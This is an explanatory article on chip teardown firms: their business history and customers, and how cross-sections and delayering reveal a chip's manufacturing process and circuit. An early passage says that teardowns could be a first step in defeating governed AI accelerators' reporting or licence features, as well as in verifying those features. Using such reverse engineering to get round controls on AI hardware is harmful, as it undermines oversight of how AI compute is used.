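# Commercial teardown firms and the imaging of leading-edge chips

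## What teardown firms sell and who pays for it

Chip teardown firms buy electronic products on the open market, take the chips out, cut or strip them, photograph them under electron microscopes and sell what they learn. The largest is TechInsights, of Ottawa. Chipmakers pay it to find out how a rival built something, and patent owners pay it for proof that a rival used their inventions. In recent years governments, investors and reporters have also come to rely on this work, largely because of China. Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, disclose very little about how they make their processors, but teardown firms can buy Huawei's phones and examine the chips inside.

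Teardown firms are also relevant to AI governance proposals for governed accelerators, which are AI chips with built-in features that report, verify or restrict how or where someone uses them. Such a chip might send signed reports of its location or stop working without a current licence. Someone who wanted to defeat those features could start by hiring a teardown firm to see how the chip works inside, and so could an inspector who wanted to confirm that the features are there.

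### What is inside a chip

The black rectangle that most people call a chip is a package, a casing that protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. The die is the piece of silicon inside that carries the circuit. One package can hold several dies. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a 2009 overview by Torrance and James, two engineers at the Ottawa firm Chipworks, gives the example of an 8 GB iPod nano. X-rays showed that its memory consisted of two packages, each containing a stack of four dies.

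The transistors, the switches that do the computing, are in the silicon at the bottom of a die. In most advanced chips of the past decade, current runs through thin upright ridges called fins, and a gate that crosses the fins turns it on and off. Layers of metal wiring lie above the transistors, joined to one another by short vertical plugs. The lowest wires connect transistors within a single logic gate, while the highest are far thicker and carry power across the die. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found fourteen metal layers in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, which has a die of about 140 square millimetres. The pitch, the distance at which the wires repeat, ranges from 32.5 nanometres for the finest wires to 4,600 for the coarsest.

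A node is the trade name of a manufacturing generation, such as "7 nm". The name once roughly matched the size of a real feature, but it no longer does. SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on a process it calls N+3, which Ahmad and Wagner class as a third version of 7 nm, yet the fins repeat about every 32 nm and the gates every 57 nm. Intel's newest process is called 18A, for 18 ångströms or 1.8 nm, but the finest wires in the Panther Lake processors Intel ships on it have a pitch of 36 nm. SMIC's finest wires are closer together than Intel's, but Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's transistor density 38% below that of 18A's high-density designs. They concede that their own headline rests on a cherry-picked metric. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for the signal wires on the front. Neither the node name nor any single pitch is enough to judge a process, which is a large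 part of why people pay for full sets of measurements.

The measurements come in several grades, the shallowest of which is a product teardown. The analyst takes the product apart, photographs the boards and lists the components, sometimes with an estimate of what they cost. This can be enough to identify suppliers without an electron microscope. When SemiAnalysis, the research company that published Ahmad and Wagner's work, opened its Huawei Mate 80 phones, it found Samsung memory in the 12 GB version. The 16 GB phones contained some packages from Samsung and some from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, and the marking on the CXMT package dated it to the 45th week of 2025.

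Process analysis measures the shapes and spacings of the structures in a die and identifies their materials, to work out how the manufacturer made it. Most of the evidence comes from a cross-section, a vertical cut that exposes all the layers from the side. Because the analysis describes the manufacturing method, its results would be much the same for two chips from the same production line, even if the chips computed entirely different things.

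Circuit extraction recovers the design of a particular chip. The laboratory removes the layers one at a time, photographs each from above, and traces the transistors and wires through the stack to produce a schematic and a netlist, which lists the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. Torrance and James already thought in 2009 that this got harder with every generation, when they were working on 45 nm chips with up to twelve metal layers and, in some cases, hundreds of millions of gates. Chipworks also offered system-level analysis, in which engineers attach probes to a running device and record its signals.

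People use "teardown" for all of these, so readers can't tell from a headline that a firm has "torn down" an accelerator whether anyone recovered even one logic gate of its circuit. Even a complete netlist would not contain the data stored in a working chip, such as a cryptographic key written into its memory after manufacture, and extracting that data takes other techniques.

### From MOSAID to TechInsights

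The business grew out of MOSAID, an Ottawa technology company that began dissecting memory chips in the 1980s and producing reports with detailed circuit schematics. According to OBJ's *Intelligent move*, a profile in the city's business press, MOSAID spun the group off in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights, which later became TechInsights. Terry Ludlow, a co-founder of Semiconductor Insights, also founded Chipworks. The two Ottawa firms then competed for about 25 years.

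On 2 June 2016 Chipworks and TechInsights announced a merger under the TechInsights name. John Day, who ran TechInsights and stayed in charge, told OBJ that the two were "easily the No. 1 and 2 provider" of this kind of intelligence in the world. Day was promoting his own business, but the claim is not implausible, since TechInsights (2016) counted 37 of the 50 largest owners of US patents among the two firms' clients. AXIO Data Group, the British company that owned TechInsights, kept a majority of the merged business. Ludlow and Julia Elvidge, the president of Chipworks, took a minority stake.

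AXIO sold within a year. In May 2017 Oakley Capital, a London private equity firm, agreed to buy a majority stake in TechInsights through its third fund. Private Equity Wire reported an expected investment of $49.9 million, and Sharecast's *Oakley Capital completes acquisition of TechInsights majority stake* gave the final sum as $49.7 million. Accounts made public with the deal, which treat the two merged firms as one for all of 2016, show revenue of about $45 million and earnings of $12.6 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. TechInsights was a small company with a healthy margin of 28%, serving an industry thousands of times its size. AXIO, which was owned by Epiris, made a fivefold return on the sale, according to the headline of Media Mergers' *Epiris’ AXIO Group nets 5x return from sale of TechInsights*.

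Oakley wanted to shift TechInsights from one-off projects, such as investigations for patent disputes, toward syndicated reports. The company could sell each report to many subscribers instead of a single client, while the cost of sectioning the chip stayed the same. It also had decades of old analyses on file, which it could resell at almost no cost.

TechInsights then bought market research firms, so that subscribers could get forecasts as well as chip cross-sections. The purchases included VLSI Research of San Jose, which analysed the economics of the chip industry, and the Boston firm Strategy Analytics, which CVC's *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics* (2022) described as strongest in wireless and automotive research. It also acquired The Linley Group and The McClean Report. I-Connect007 counted IC Knowledge, whose founder had built models of what chips cost to manufacture, as the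 fifth such acquisition in less than two years. Gavin Carter, the chief executive, told Oakley Capital that subscriptions let the company "serve a broader market". The extent of the shift to subscriptions is unclear, because Oakley Capital's *TechInsights*, the investor's own profile of the company, puts recurring revenue at 80% in one place and 65% in another.

In December 2021 Oakley announced that its third fund was selling out at about 18.8 times the money it had invested, or roughly 82% a year, before costs. The deal closed in March 2022. According to CVC, the main buyer was Oakley's own fourth fund, which took a majority alongside CVC Growth, part of another private equity group. Oakley was therefore on both sides of much of the deal, although CVC's outside money gives some check on the price. Multiplying the $49.7 million of 2017 by 18.8 gives about $930 million. This is a rough estimate,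 because neither side published a price, the third fund may have put in more to pay for acquisitions, and the multiple may include earlier payouts. But the order of magnitude is probably right, which is striking for a business that had $45 million of revenue five years earlier.

TechInsights may be about to be sold again. In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner wrote that TechInsights' owners were selling the company. Their own employer had just become its direct competitor. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* repeated the claim and noted that nobody had officially confirmed it. On 27 August, Oakley Capital Investments' *Update note from QuotedData* still listed TechInsights as an Oakley holding. Oakley Capital Investments, which is listed in London and invests its shareholders' money in Oakley's funds, paid for that research.

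On 28 October, the listed vehicle Oakley Capital Investments announced in its *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update* that it had agreed to sell parts of its stakes in five Oakley funds for €295 million, including 23% of its interest in Fund IV, which holds TechInsights. The deal transfers interests in the funds to other investors and does not involve the sale of individual companies, so it is not evidence that TechInsights has a new owner. In the public record, only a rival has reported the sale of TechInsights.

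The owners of TechInsights would at least be selling a company whose value has risen. Oakley Capital Investments' *Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) credited TechInsights with 13 pence of growth in net asset value per share and attributed it to demand from the AI boom. That growth is worth about £22 million to the listed vehicle alone.

### Who buys, and what they pay

Torrance and James divided the customers into those who want technical information and those who want information about patents. The technical customers mostly work inside manufacturing companies, in product development, benchmarking or strategic marketing. They want to know what a competitor has put into production, rather than what it announced at a conference. Jason Abt, TechInsights's chief technology officer, compared this to Ford buying the latest GMC or Chevy. The big chipmakers own the same kinds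 of microscope and could do the job themselves, but Abt told OBJ that they mostly choose not to because "it's by no means cost-effective". This seems right, since ten chipmakers that each sectioned the same phone processor would all be paying to produce the same information.

Patent customers are lawyers, the intellectual property departments of large companies, and firms that own patents only to license them. They want what the trade calls evidence of use. A patent claim lists elements, and to show literal infringement the owner has to find every one of them in the accused product. If one element is a nitride layer left on the side of a transistor gate, no datasheet will mention it, so somebody has to cut the gate open and look. The report can cover just the feature that the claim describes, and the opposing side's experts will examine every image in it. That scrutiny has probably raised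 the standard of evidence across the trade, since the same laboratories also serve other customers.

A third, smaller line of work, unrelated to rivalry, is reverse engineering discontinued chips so that somebody can build replacements. Airliners, warships and nuclear reactors outlast the chips inside them, and an operator may pay for this work when a supplier stops making a part.

The newer customers mostly want conclusions about companies and countries. TechInsights now has separate offerings for people in finance, procurement, supply-chain management and sustainability, as well as for engineers. The trade site SemiWiki lists government and regulatory bodies as customers, along with investment firms that use the research to check a target's technology before an acquisition. Investors can benefit from knowing the maker's name on a memory package before the supplier's next results come out.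 A cross-section is also one of the few ways a government that restricts exports of chipmaking tools can see what a restricted company achieved without them.

Journalists seldom pay for teardowns in the ordinary way. The firms publish some results free because a striking finding about Huawei is good advertising, and the press reports them. Tom's Hardware's article on the Kirin 9030 is almost entirely a retelling of the free part of SemiAnalysis's report. In other cases a news organisation asks for the work, as Bloomberg did with the Huawei phone that TechInsights opened in 2023. Either way, the firms choose what the public sees, and they have good commercial reasons to favour a surprising headline and keep back the detail.

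Subscribers can draw on old reports as well as new ones. Oakley Capital's *Spotlight* describes Insightful Chat, an AI research assistant that uses TechInsights's archive of reports and images, which covers more than 35 years, to answer questions. A customer asking about an older chip may find that TechInsights has already torn it down.

OBJ reported that the company had about 400 employees during the pandemic. Half were in the Ottawa region and the rest were at offices in Denver, Warsaw and northern California, with sales and support staff elsewhere in Europe and Asia. Oakley's figure of "200+" engineers and experts is consistent with that total if the other half work in sales, writing and administration.

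Prices are harder to establish. TechInsights sells annual subscriptions but will not name most of its customers, and SemiAnalysis gives readers a sales address for custom teardowns without quoting a fee. Abt's mention of "hundreds of customers" allows a crude estimate. If that means 200 to 500, and revenue were still at its 2016 level of $45 million, the average customer would have been paying $90,000 to $225,000 a year. Revenue had surely grown by then, so the true average was probably higher. The average also mixes small subscriptions with large litigation projects, and it is no guide to the price of extracting a whole modern processor's circuit, which would be a much larger job. For the standard products, though, the estimate suggests prices that a mid-sized company could easily afford, as could a state.

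### The rivals

Yole Group, a French market-research company, comes at the same objects from the cost side. Its analysts take a device apart and estimate what the manufacturer spent to make it. The core of any such estimate is geometry. Chipmakers build dies side by side on a round wafer, normally 300 mm across, and the number of whole dies that fit is approximately

N ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of one die. The second term allows for the partial dies lost around the edge. With the Kirin 9030's 140 mm² this gives about 450 dies per wafer. The MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner sectioned for comparison, measures only 29 mm² and comes out at about 2,300. The cost of a good die is then the cost of processing the wafer divided by N times the yield, the yield being the fraction of dies that work.

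A teardown gives the die area, A, directly. It also shows how many layers the chip has and how finely the manufacturer patterned them, which helps in estimating the wafer's cost. It cannot reveal the yield, because only dies that passed their tests are sold. A cost study of a Chinese processor therefore has to guess the yield, which is the figure that people arguing about export controls would most like to know.

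Yole is not alone in this niche. TechInsights sells cost analysis too, and bought IC Knowledge partly for that purpose.

SemiAnalysis is the most direct challenger. It began as a newsletter and research business about six years ago and has no outside investors. On 14 June 2026 it announced the SemiAnalysis Teardown Engineering & Evaluation Lab, or STEEL, in Hillsboro, Oregon, after spending a year and a half building it. The lab's first public report was the Kirin 9030 study. SemiAnalysis plans to publish free teardowns of consumer chips regularly but to concentrate on paid work on datacenter hardware for its major clients. It says it has already done such work, including reverse engineering an optical engine, a stack of chips that moves data as light, belonging to a large customer of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. These existing customers for opening advanced datacenter chips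 are the most relevant fact about STEEL for governed accelerators.

SemiAnalysis publishes the pitches, fin shapes, transistor density and even a forecast of SMIC's next two processes for free. It charges for its analysis of the process flow, the sequence of steps SMIC uses to build the chip. This suggests that the industry values the process flow analysis more than the free material.

Ahmad and Wagner also wrote that TechInsights had enjoyed "virtually no credible competition for decades", had underinvested in equipment as a result, and now had less revenue than SemiAnalysis. These are a competitor's remarks, made on the day it opened for business. The claim about competition is hard to reconcile with the history, because TechInsights and Chipworks competed for the same customers until 2016. The revenue claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence of whose laboratory is better, because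 SemiAnalysis earned most of its reputation, and presumably most of its money, from research and subscriptions that involve no microscope. Underinvestment in equipment is plausible for a company owned by private equity, but an outsider can't check it.

At the other end of the scale, independent die photographers strip a chip to the silicon, photograph it and post the picture online. Their images show the floor plan, meaning which functional blocks the die contains, how big they are and where they sit. This is the coarsest level of knowledge about a chip's interior, and it is often available for free. SemiAnalysis had never opened the Kirin 9020, the predecessor of the 9030, so it compared a die photograph by someone who goes by the name Kurnal with the laboratory's own image of the newer chip. The comparison showed that a 128-kilobyte block of cache memory had shrunk from 0.0477 to 0.0392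 mm² and that the number of graphics units had risen from four to six. For the smallest processor cores, Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from the die photographs whether Huawei had changed the design or merely shrunk it, so they inferred the answer from speed and power tests on working phones. A floor plan also doesn't show fin pitch or wiring.

### Why the trade is legal

Torrance and James wrote that people most often asked them whether any of this is legal, and they answered with an emphatic yes. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statute supports their answer. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a right in "mask works", the layout patterns used to build the layers of a chip. Before then, a company could photograph a competitor's die, trace the layout and sell a copy, and it was doubtful whether copyright or patent law could stop it. The Act gives the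 owner of a registered layout ten years of exclusive rights to reproduce it and to sell chips that embody it.

Congress made an exception that lets people reproduce the layout for "teaching, analyzing, or evaluating the concepts or techniques" in it, and then use what they learned in an original layout of their own. An engineer can therefore study a rival's memory cell and design a better one, but cannot trace the rival's cell and send it to a factory. Japan, the European Union and other jurisdictions have similar laws. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

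The exception does not cover patents, so a company that discovers a patented technique in a competitor's chip still needs a licence to use it. Abt made a similar point to OBJ when he said that customers "aren't going to blindly copy what they see because it's proprietary". Software stored in the chip comes under copyright law, which has separate rules about breaking digital locks, so permission to analyse a circuit does not extend to decrypting the firmware that runs on it. The Act also does not require anyone to sell a chip to a teardown firm. Phones are easy to buy, but accelerators that a supplier places only with selected datacenters are harder to get. A government that dislikes the results can also try to cut a firm off from its samples and customers, as China did when it blacklisted TechInsights in 2025.

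## How a cross-section identifies a manufacturing process

Process analysis can work from a few very thin slices of a die because designers build nearly all of a processor's logic from small standard units that repeat in rows. A slice half a micrometre wide can show the dimensions that matter most. The MediaTek Helio G99, which Ahmad and Wagner used as their comparison chip, is a useful example. It goes into phones that cost about $100, and TSMC is known to make it on a process called N6, which makes it easier to see where the method goes wrong.

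### From the package to the bare die

Analysts X-ray a package before they open it. A plain X-ray shows the contents overlaid in one flat image, while computed tomography (CT) combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional model, in which an analyst can count and measure the dies. Sometimes those measurements are nearly enough to identify the process. Ahmad and Wagner estimated the size of the CXMT memory dies in one of Huawei's phones from a CT scan, and their estimate was consistent with the known density of CXMT's G4 process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre. This works for memory because capacity and area together give the density of the cells. It would not work for a processor such as the Helio G99, whose area depends on how many cores and other blocks MediaTek chose to include.

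Acid or mechanical grinding then removes the package. The bare die usually carries a part number and often the designer's initials. These markings are good evidence of who designed the chip but not of who made it, because companies such as MediaTek outsource manufacturing. Part numbers are also easy to miscopy. For the main chip in Samsung's Galaxy S26+ phone, TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) gives the die's number as S5E9965, but the firm's *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Transistor Characterization* (2026) gives S5E9956. One of these is presumably a typo.

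Even the size of a die depends on which edges are measured. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* lists that chip as 10.50 by 10.23 mm measured from the die seals, the protective border around the circuit, and 10.66 by 10.39 mm for the whole piece of silicon, a 3% difference in area.

### Choosing where to cut

Analysts use a photograph of the die to choose where to cut, and the choice can change the answer. Designers build digital circuits from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a small fixed job such as a single logic operation. Every cell pairs n-type with p-type transistors, the two complementary kinds of switch, and all the cells in a row have the same height. Manufacturers often offer several libraries for one process. TSMC's N6 has a high-density library with two fins per transistor and a high-performance library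 with three, which drives more current but takes up more area. Ahmad and Wagner cut into one of the Helio G99's small Cortex-A55 processor cores and found high-density cells, as one would expect in a chip that has to be cheap.

Some chips use more than one cell library. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, which TSMC made on its 7 nm process, N7, mostly uses two-fin cells 240 nm high with a gate every 57 nm. Its fastest core, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, uses three-fin cells 300 nm high with a gate every 64 nm. A laboratory that cut into only that core would have thought N7 was much coarser than it is.

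A cut can also miss its target. Ahmad and Wagner looked for a second library in the Kirin 9030's graphics units. Their slice showed rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, in alternating orientations, which looked like a very unusual kind of logic. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the elements in a sample, revealed that the slice had gone through a block of SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches, right beside the graphics logic. The memory cell was 406 nm high, against 228 nm for the logic cells elsewhere on the die. Mistaking it for logic would have led to an estimate of little more than half the real density of SMIC's process.

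### Slicing and imaging

A transmission electron microscope (TEM) needs a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through, typically tens of nanometres. Technicians make one with a focused ion beam, which mills away the silicon on both sides of the chosen spot until only a thin wall remains. According to DAC's conference listing *Decoding from Token to Lithography* (2026), SemiAnalysis's laboratory has an ion-beam tool, a plasma version, X-ray tomography and several electron microscopes. Standard reports such as TechInsights' *Apple APL1W10 A16 Bionic Processor TSMC 4 nm FinFET Advanced CMOS Essentials* also include bevels, for which technicians polish the die at a shallow angle so that successive layers appear side by side at the surface.

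Torrance and James relied mainly on cross-sections because a photograph from above, though easier to take, shows a structure's outline but not its depth. They also used scanning capacitance microscopy to see the doping, the traces of other elements that make silicon n-type or p-type.

The analyst needs at least two slices at right angles to each other, because the gates run across the fins. A slice across the fins shows them end-on and also shows the height of the cells. A slice along the fins cuts through one gate after another. The wiring layers, which engineers number upward from M0, alternate in direction, so M0 and M2 appear end-on in the slice across the fins, and M1 and M3 appear end-on in the slice along them. Together, the two slices give the four most commonly quoted dimensions.

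| Dimension | What it measures | Slice that shows it | Helio G99 (TSMC N6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Distance between the centres of neighbouring fins in one transistor | Across the fins | 34 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch | Distance from one gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact between them | Along the fins | 57 nm |
| Cell height | Height of one row of standard cells | Across the fins | 240 nm |
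| Minimum metal pitch | Smallest repeat distance among the wiring layers | Depends on the layer; here across the fins | About 40 nm |

The images behind such numbers cover very small areas. Ahmad and Wagner's image of the Helio's standard cells is 562.5 nm wide, enough for about two rows. If the die were square, spanning it would take nearly ten thousand such images. The regularity of the layout makes up for much of the small sample size, but not all of it. They measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, while the usual figure for N7, from which N6 inherits its pitches, is 33 nm. The higher value was consistent across the region they sampled, and they did not explain it. They also measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm instead of 40, probably because the wires there were sparse and each empty track increases the distance to the next wire.

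A slightly crooked cut causes little error in the measured spacings. A slice that is off perpendicular by an angle θ stretches every spacing by a factor of 1/cos θ, which adds 0.4% at 5 degrees and 1.5% at 10.

Shapes are harder to measure than spacings. The Helio's fins measured 7.8 times as tall as they are wide, with tops rounded to a radius of 2.8 nm. Ahmad and Wagner warn that such figures are only approximate because they come from a handful of cuts, and they trust the difference between the two chips more than either number.

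The grey levels in an electron image only suggest which materials are present. X-ray spectroscopy identifies them more reliably. When the microscope's beam knocks an inner electron out of an atom, the atom can emit an X-ray whose energy is characteristic of the element, so the analyst can map where the copper or cobalt is. The method works least well in the thinnest films, where much of the signal comes from adjacent material. Torrance and James were already dealing with insulating layers 1.2 to 1.5 nm thick in 2009, and described chemical analysis at that scale as "counting atoms".

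### What alternating line widths reveal

The spacings also give clues to how the factory printed the pattern. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools can print lines at a pitch of roughly 80 nm in one exposure. For anything much finer, a factory needs either extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools or a way to multiply the lines that DUV tools print.

The usual way is self-aligned double patterning. The factory prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch P. It coats them with a film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where there was one ridge. In the common scheme for copper wiring, the wires go into the gaps between the walls. If each ridge has width m and each wall has thickness s, the gaps alternate between

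m and P − m − 2s.

Double patterning produces wires of two alternating widths, which are equal only if the ridge width m is exactly P/2 − s, where P is the distance between the centres of neighbouring ridges and s is the thickness of the spacers on their sides. If P is 80 nm and s is 20 nm, 20 nm ridges give wires that are all 20 nm wide, but 22 nm ridges give wires that alternate between 22 and 18 nm. The centres of neighbouring wires are 40 nm apart in both cases. Alternating wide and narrow wires on an even grid are therefore a sign of double patterning.

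Quadruple patterning repeats the procedure, using the first set of walls as the ridges for a second set. The pitch falls to a quarter of P, and the sequence of widths repeats every four wires instead of every two. The Kirin 9030's finest wires were 21.5 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, and Ahmad and Wagner inferred from this that SMIC used quadruple patterning. The wires of about 40 nm on TSMC's N6 fitted double patterning.

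A cross-section of one region of the chip may not be enough to identify the process. The fins in the Kirin's processor cores fitted two patterning schemes, but the fin pattern in the SRAM, which the laboratory had cut through by accident, made quadruple patterning the better explanation.

This evidence is indirect. If a factory controls the width of its ridges very well, the widths will show little alternation. The widths also don't show which light the factory used. TSMC uses EUV in N6, but Ahmad and Wagner did not assign it to any layer, because their sections could distinguish double from quadruple patterning but not one wavelength from another. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further, offering subscribers the "complete lithography mask set", with the patterning technology for each layer. TechInsights has presumably never seen SMIC's masks, the stencils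 that carry the patterns, so this too must be a reconstruction.

### Calculating transistor density

Gate pitch and cell height together determine how much area a transistor occupies, so analysts combine them into a density. The usual formula is one that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It is a weighted average over two standard cells. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic gates, counts for 60%, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing, counts for 40%:

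density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND ÷ area of NAND) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop ÷ area of flip-flop).

The NAND gate has 4 transistors across 3 gate pitches. Intel presented its flip-flop as 19 gate pitches wide, and Angstronomics assumed that it contains 32 transistors. If G is the gate pitch and H the cell height, the two areas are 3GH and 19GH, and the formula becomes

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (G × H) = 1.474 ÷ (G × H).

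For N6, G is 57 nm and H is 240 nm, so their product is 13,680 square nanometres, or 0.01368 square micrometres. Dividing 1.474 by 0.01368 gives 107.7 transistors per square micrometre, or 107.7 million per square millimetre.

Ahmad and Wagner publish exactly this figure for N6. They don't say which cell widths they used, so the 3 and the 19 are inferred from the result. The inference is fairly safe, because the same constant also reproduces their density for SMIC's N+3 and their forecasts for its next two processes, all to the first decimal place. In a more independent check, Angstronomics calculated a density of 100.3 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's densest 10 nm cells, which are 272 nm high with a gate every 54 nm. Intel's own figure is 100.8 million.

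Assuming a flip-flop has 36 transistors instead of 32 would raise N6's density to about 114 million. If every process used the same flip-flop, this would change all the densities in proportion and leave the ranking the same. But flip-flops differ between manufacturers, and the formula doesn't account for that.

| Cells | Gate pitch | Cell height | Separation between neighbours | Density (million per mm²) |
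|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7, three-fin (Snapdragon 855's fastest core) | 64 nm | 300 nm | Double break | 64.6 |
| TSMC N7, two-fin | 57 nm | 240 nm | Double break | 90.6 |
| TSMC N6, two-fin | 57 nm | 240 nm | Single break | 107.7 |
| TSMC N5, two-fin | 51 nm | 210 nm | Continuous | 137.6 |

TSMC's N7 and N6 processes have the same gate pitch and cell height, so an analyst who measured only those two dimensions would mistake them for the same process. N6 is 19% denser because it separates neighbouring cells in a row with a single diffusion break, while N7 uses a double break. The double break puts two dummy gates between cells, which makes every cell one gate pitch wider. A NAND gate then spans 4 pitches and a flip-flop 20, which lowers the constant in the density formula from 1.474 to 1.24.

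N5, TSMC's 5 nm process, shows why people pay for cross-sections instead of relying on manufacturers. TSMC published no transistor dimensions for it, but at one point said that it was 1.8 times as dense as N7. Others multiplied N7's known density by 1.8 and got figures such as 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics took two electron microscope images of Apple's A15 processor from a report sample by System Plus Consulting (now part of Yole Group), measured the cells against the scale bars, and got 137.6 million, a fifth lower. That is close to the average for Apple's earlier N5 chip, the A14, which has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre.

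TSMC's number came from comparing versions of a whole Arm processor core, whose area depends on how fast the designer wants the core to run. The chip densities TSMC publishes now assume a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuitry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. These densities are not directly comparable with a Bohr density.

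### Putting a name to the process

These measurements do not identify the manufacturer by themselves. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, treats measuring a chip's dimensions and identifying its process as separate results, and identification requires a database of known processes. A firm with decades of cross-sections on file therefore has an advantage in identifying processes over a newcomer with better microscopes.

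The most useful entries in such a database are design choices, because two companies can easily arrive at the same gate pitch. One such choice is how to separate cells. N5 leaves the silicon between them unbroken and isolates neighbouring cells by tying a dummy gate to the power supply, which Angstronomics calls uncommon. Another is the number of M1 wires per gate. Ahmad and Wagner found one per gate on N6, whereas TSMC has used three for every two gates only on N7+, the N5 family and the first version of its 3 nm process. Several of these choices together can narrow the candidates to a single process.

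A process is harder to identify when it has never appeared in a chip before. The analyst then has to rule out other processes and look for similarities to the same manufacturer's older work. Yole Group examined Huawei's 2023 phone processor with CT, X-ray spectroscopy and electron microscopes. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* states that the analysts confirmed the chip was fabricated differently from its TSMC-made predecessor, and that they "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2.

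### The newest nodes

By late 2026 TechInsights had analysed chips from all three manufacturers of 2 nm-class processes: Intel's 18A, Samsung's SF2 and TSMC's N2. All three processes replace the fin with a gate-all-around transistor, in which current flows through a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Analysts therefore measure the number, width and thickness of the sheets instead of fin pitch. The density formula still applies because it does not use fin measurements.

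TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* had already shown such sheets in scanning electron microscope sections of a smartwatch chip from Samsung's 3 nm generation.

TechInsights took a Panther Lake processor out of an MSI laptop to study Intel's 18A process. Its *Intel Panther Lake18A (16th Gen) Advanced Packaging Quick Look* (2026) appeared on 18 February. Its full study of structures and materials, *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Process Analysis* (2026), followed on 23 April.

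Samsung's chip took longer to reach the laboratory. MacRumors' *Samsung Announces World's First 2nm Mobile Chip Ahead of Apple* (2025) reported the announcement of the Exynos 2600 on 19 December, but TechInsights had to extract the chip from a Galaxy S26+. It published the floor plan on 16 April 2026 and its *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) on 1 June, more than five months after the announcement.

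N2 is the latest TSMC process to reach the iPhone. Apple put the iPhone 18 Pro, with its A20 Pro processor, on sale on 18 September 2026, according to *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. By early December, less than twelve weeks later, TechInsights was advertising an analysis that identified N2 gate-all-around technology in the chip. The firms evidently need only a few months to describe a new product's manufacturing process.

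When the die photographer Kurnal ground down a Panther Lake chip, the picture of its main die came out blurry. HotHardware's *Intel Panther Lake-H High-Res Die Shots Reveal 18A CPU Design* attributes the blur to the power wiring on the back of Intel's 18A dies. A vertical slice is affected much less because it cuts through the wiring on both sides.

A cross-section shows how one product uses a process, which may fall short of what the process can do. Intel offers two 18A libraries, with cells 180 and 160 nm high, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. At the same gate pitch, the shorter cells would be 12.5% denser. Panther Lake uses the taller cells heavily, which Ahmad and Wagner say is why its finest wires repeat every 36 nm although the process allows 32 nm.

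TechInsights stressed in its July webinar, *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026), that the first high-volume products on all three processes are phones and laptops, not AI chips. So when an AI accelerator on one of these nodes comes out, the laboratories will probably already have a reference cross-section on file from a phone or laptop that anyone could buy.

### Yield, volume, cost and function

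The publicity for the same webinar gives Samsung's SF2 yield as 50% to 60%, without a source. The number probably came from the company's market analysts, since a laboratory that buys finished products never sees the failed dies. Yole Group is more open about this and lists the yields as "hypotheses" in the table of contents of its study of Huawei's processor.

A cross-section doesn't show production volume either. A phone bought in a shop proves that the manufacturer can make chips good enough to sell, and a date code on the package shows roughly when, but a section through the thousandth chip looks the same as one through the ten-millionth. Without the yield, analysts can also only estimate the cost of a working chip. Measuring speed and leakage requires electrical tests on the transistors, which TechInsights sells as separate reports. Its *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H)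 Transistor Characterization* (2026) came out two weeks after the process analysis of the same chip.

A cross-section also can't show what a circuit does. The slice through the Helio's processor core crosses two rows of cells at one point. It shows the transistors there and the cut ends of the wires above them, but not where those wires lead. Tracing them from layer to layer requires circuit extraction.

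## How delayering and imaging recover a circuit

Circuit extraction starts with packaged chips and ends with a netlist. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, divides the work into five stages. Each stage uses the output of the previous one, so errors accumulate.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | A typical error and its effect |
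|---|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation | Packaged chips | Dies stripped to a chosen layer | Uneven removal leaves residue over some wires and destroys others |
| Imaging | A stripped die | Thousands of overlapping image tiles | Dust or poor contrast hides a wire |
| Stitching and stacking | Image tiles | One mosaic per layer, aligned with its neighbours | A shift of a few nanometres joins the wrong wires |
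| Recognition | Mosaics | Outlines of wires, vias, transistors and cells | A false bridge between two wires becomes a short circuit |
| Netlist extraction | Outlines | Logic gates and their connections | A misread standard cell gives the wrong logic wherever that cell appears |

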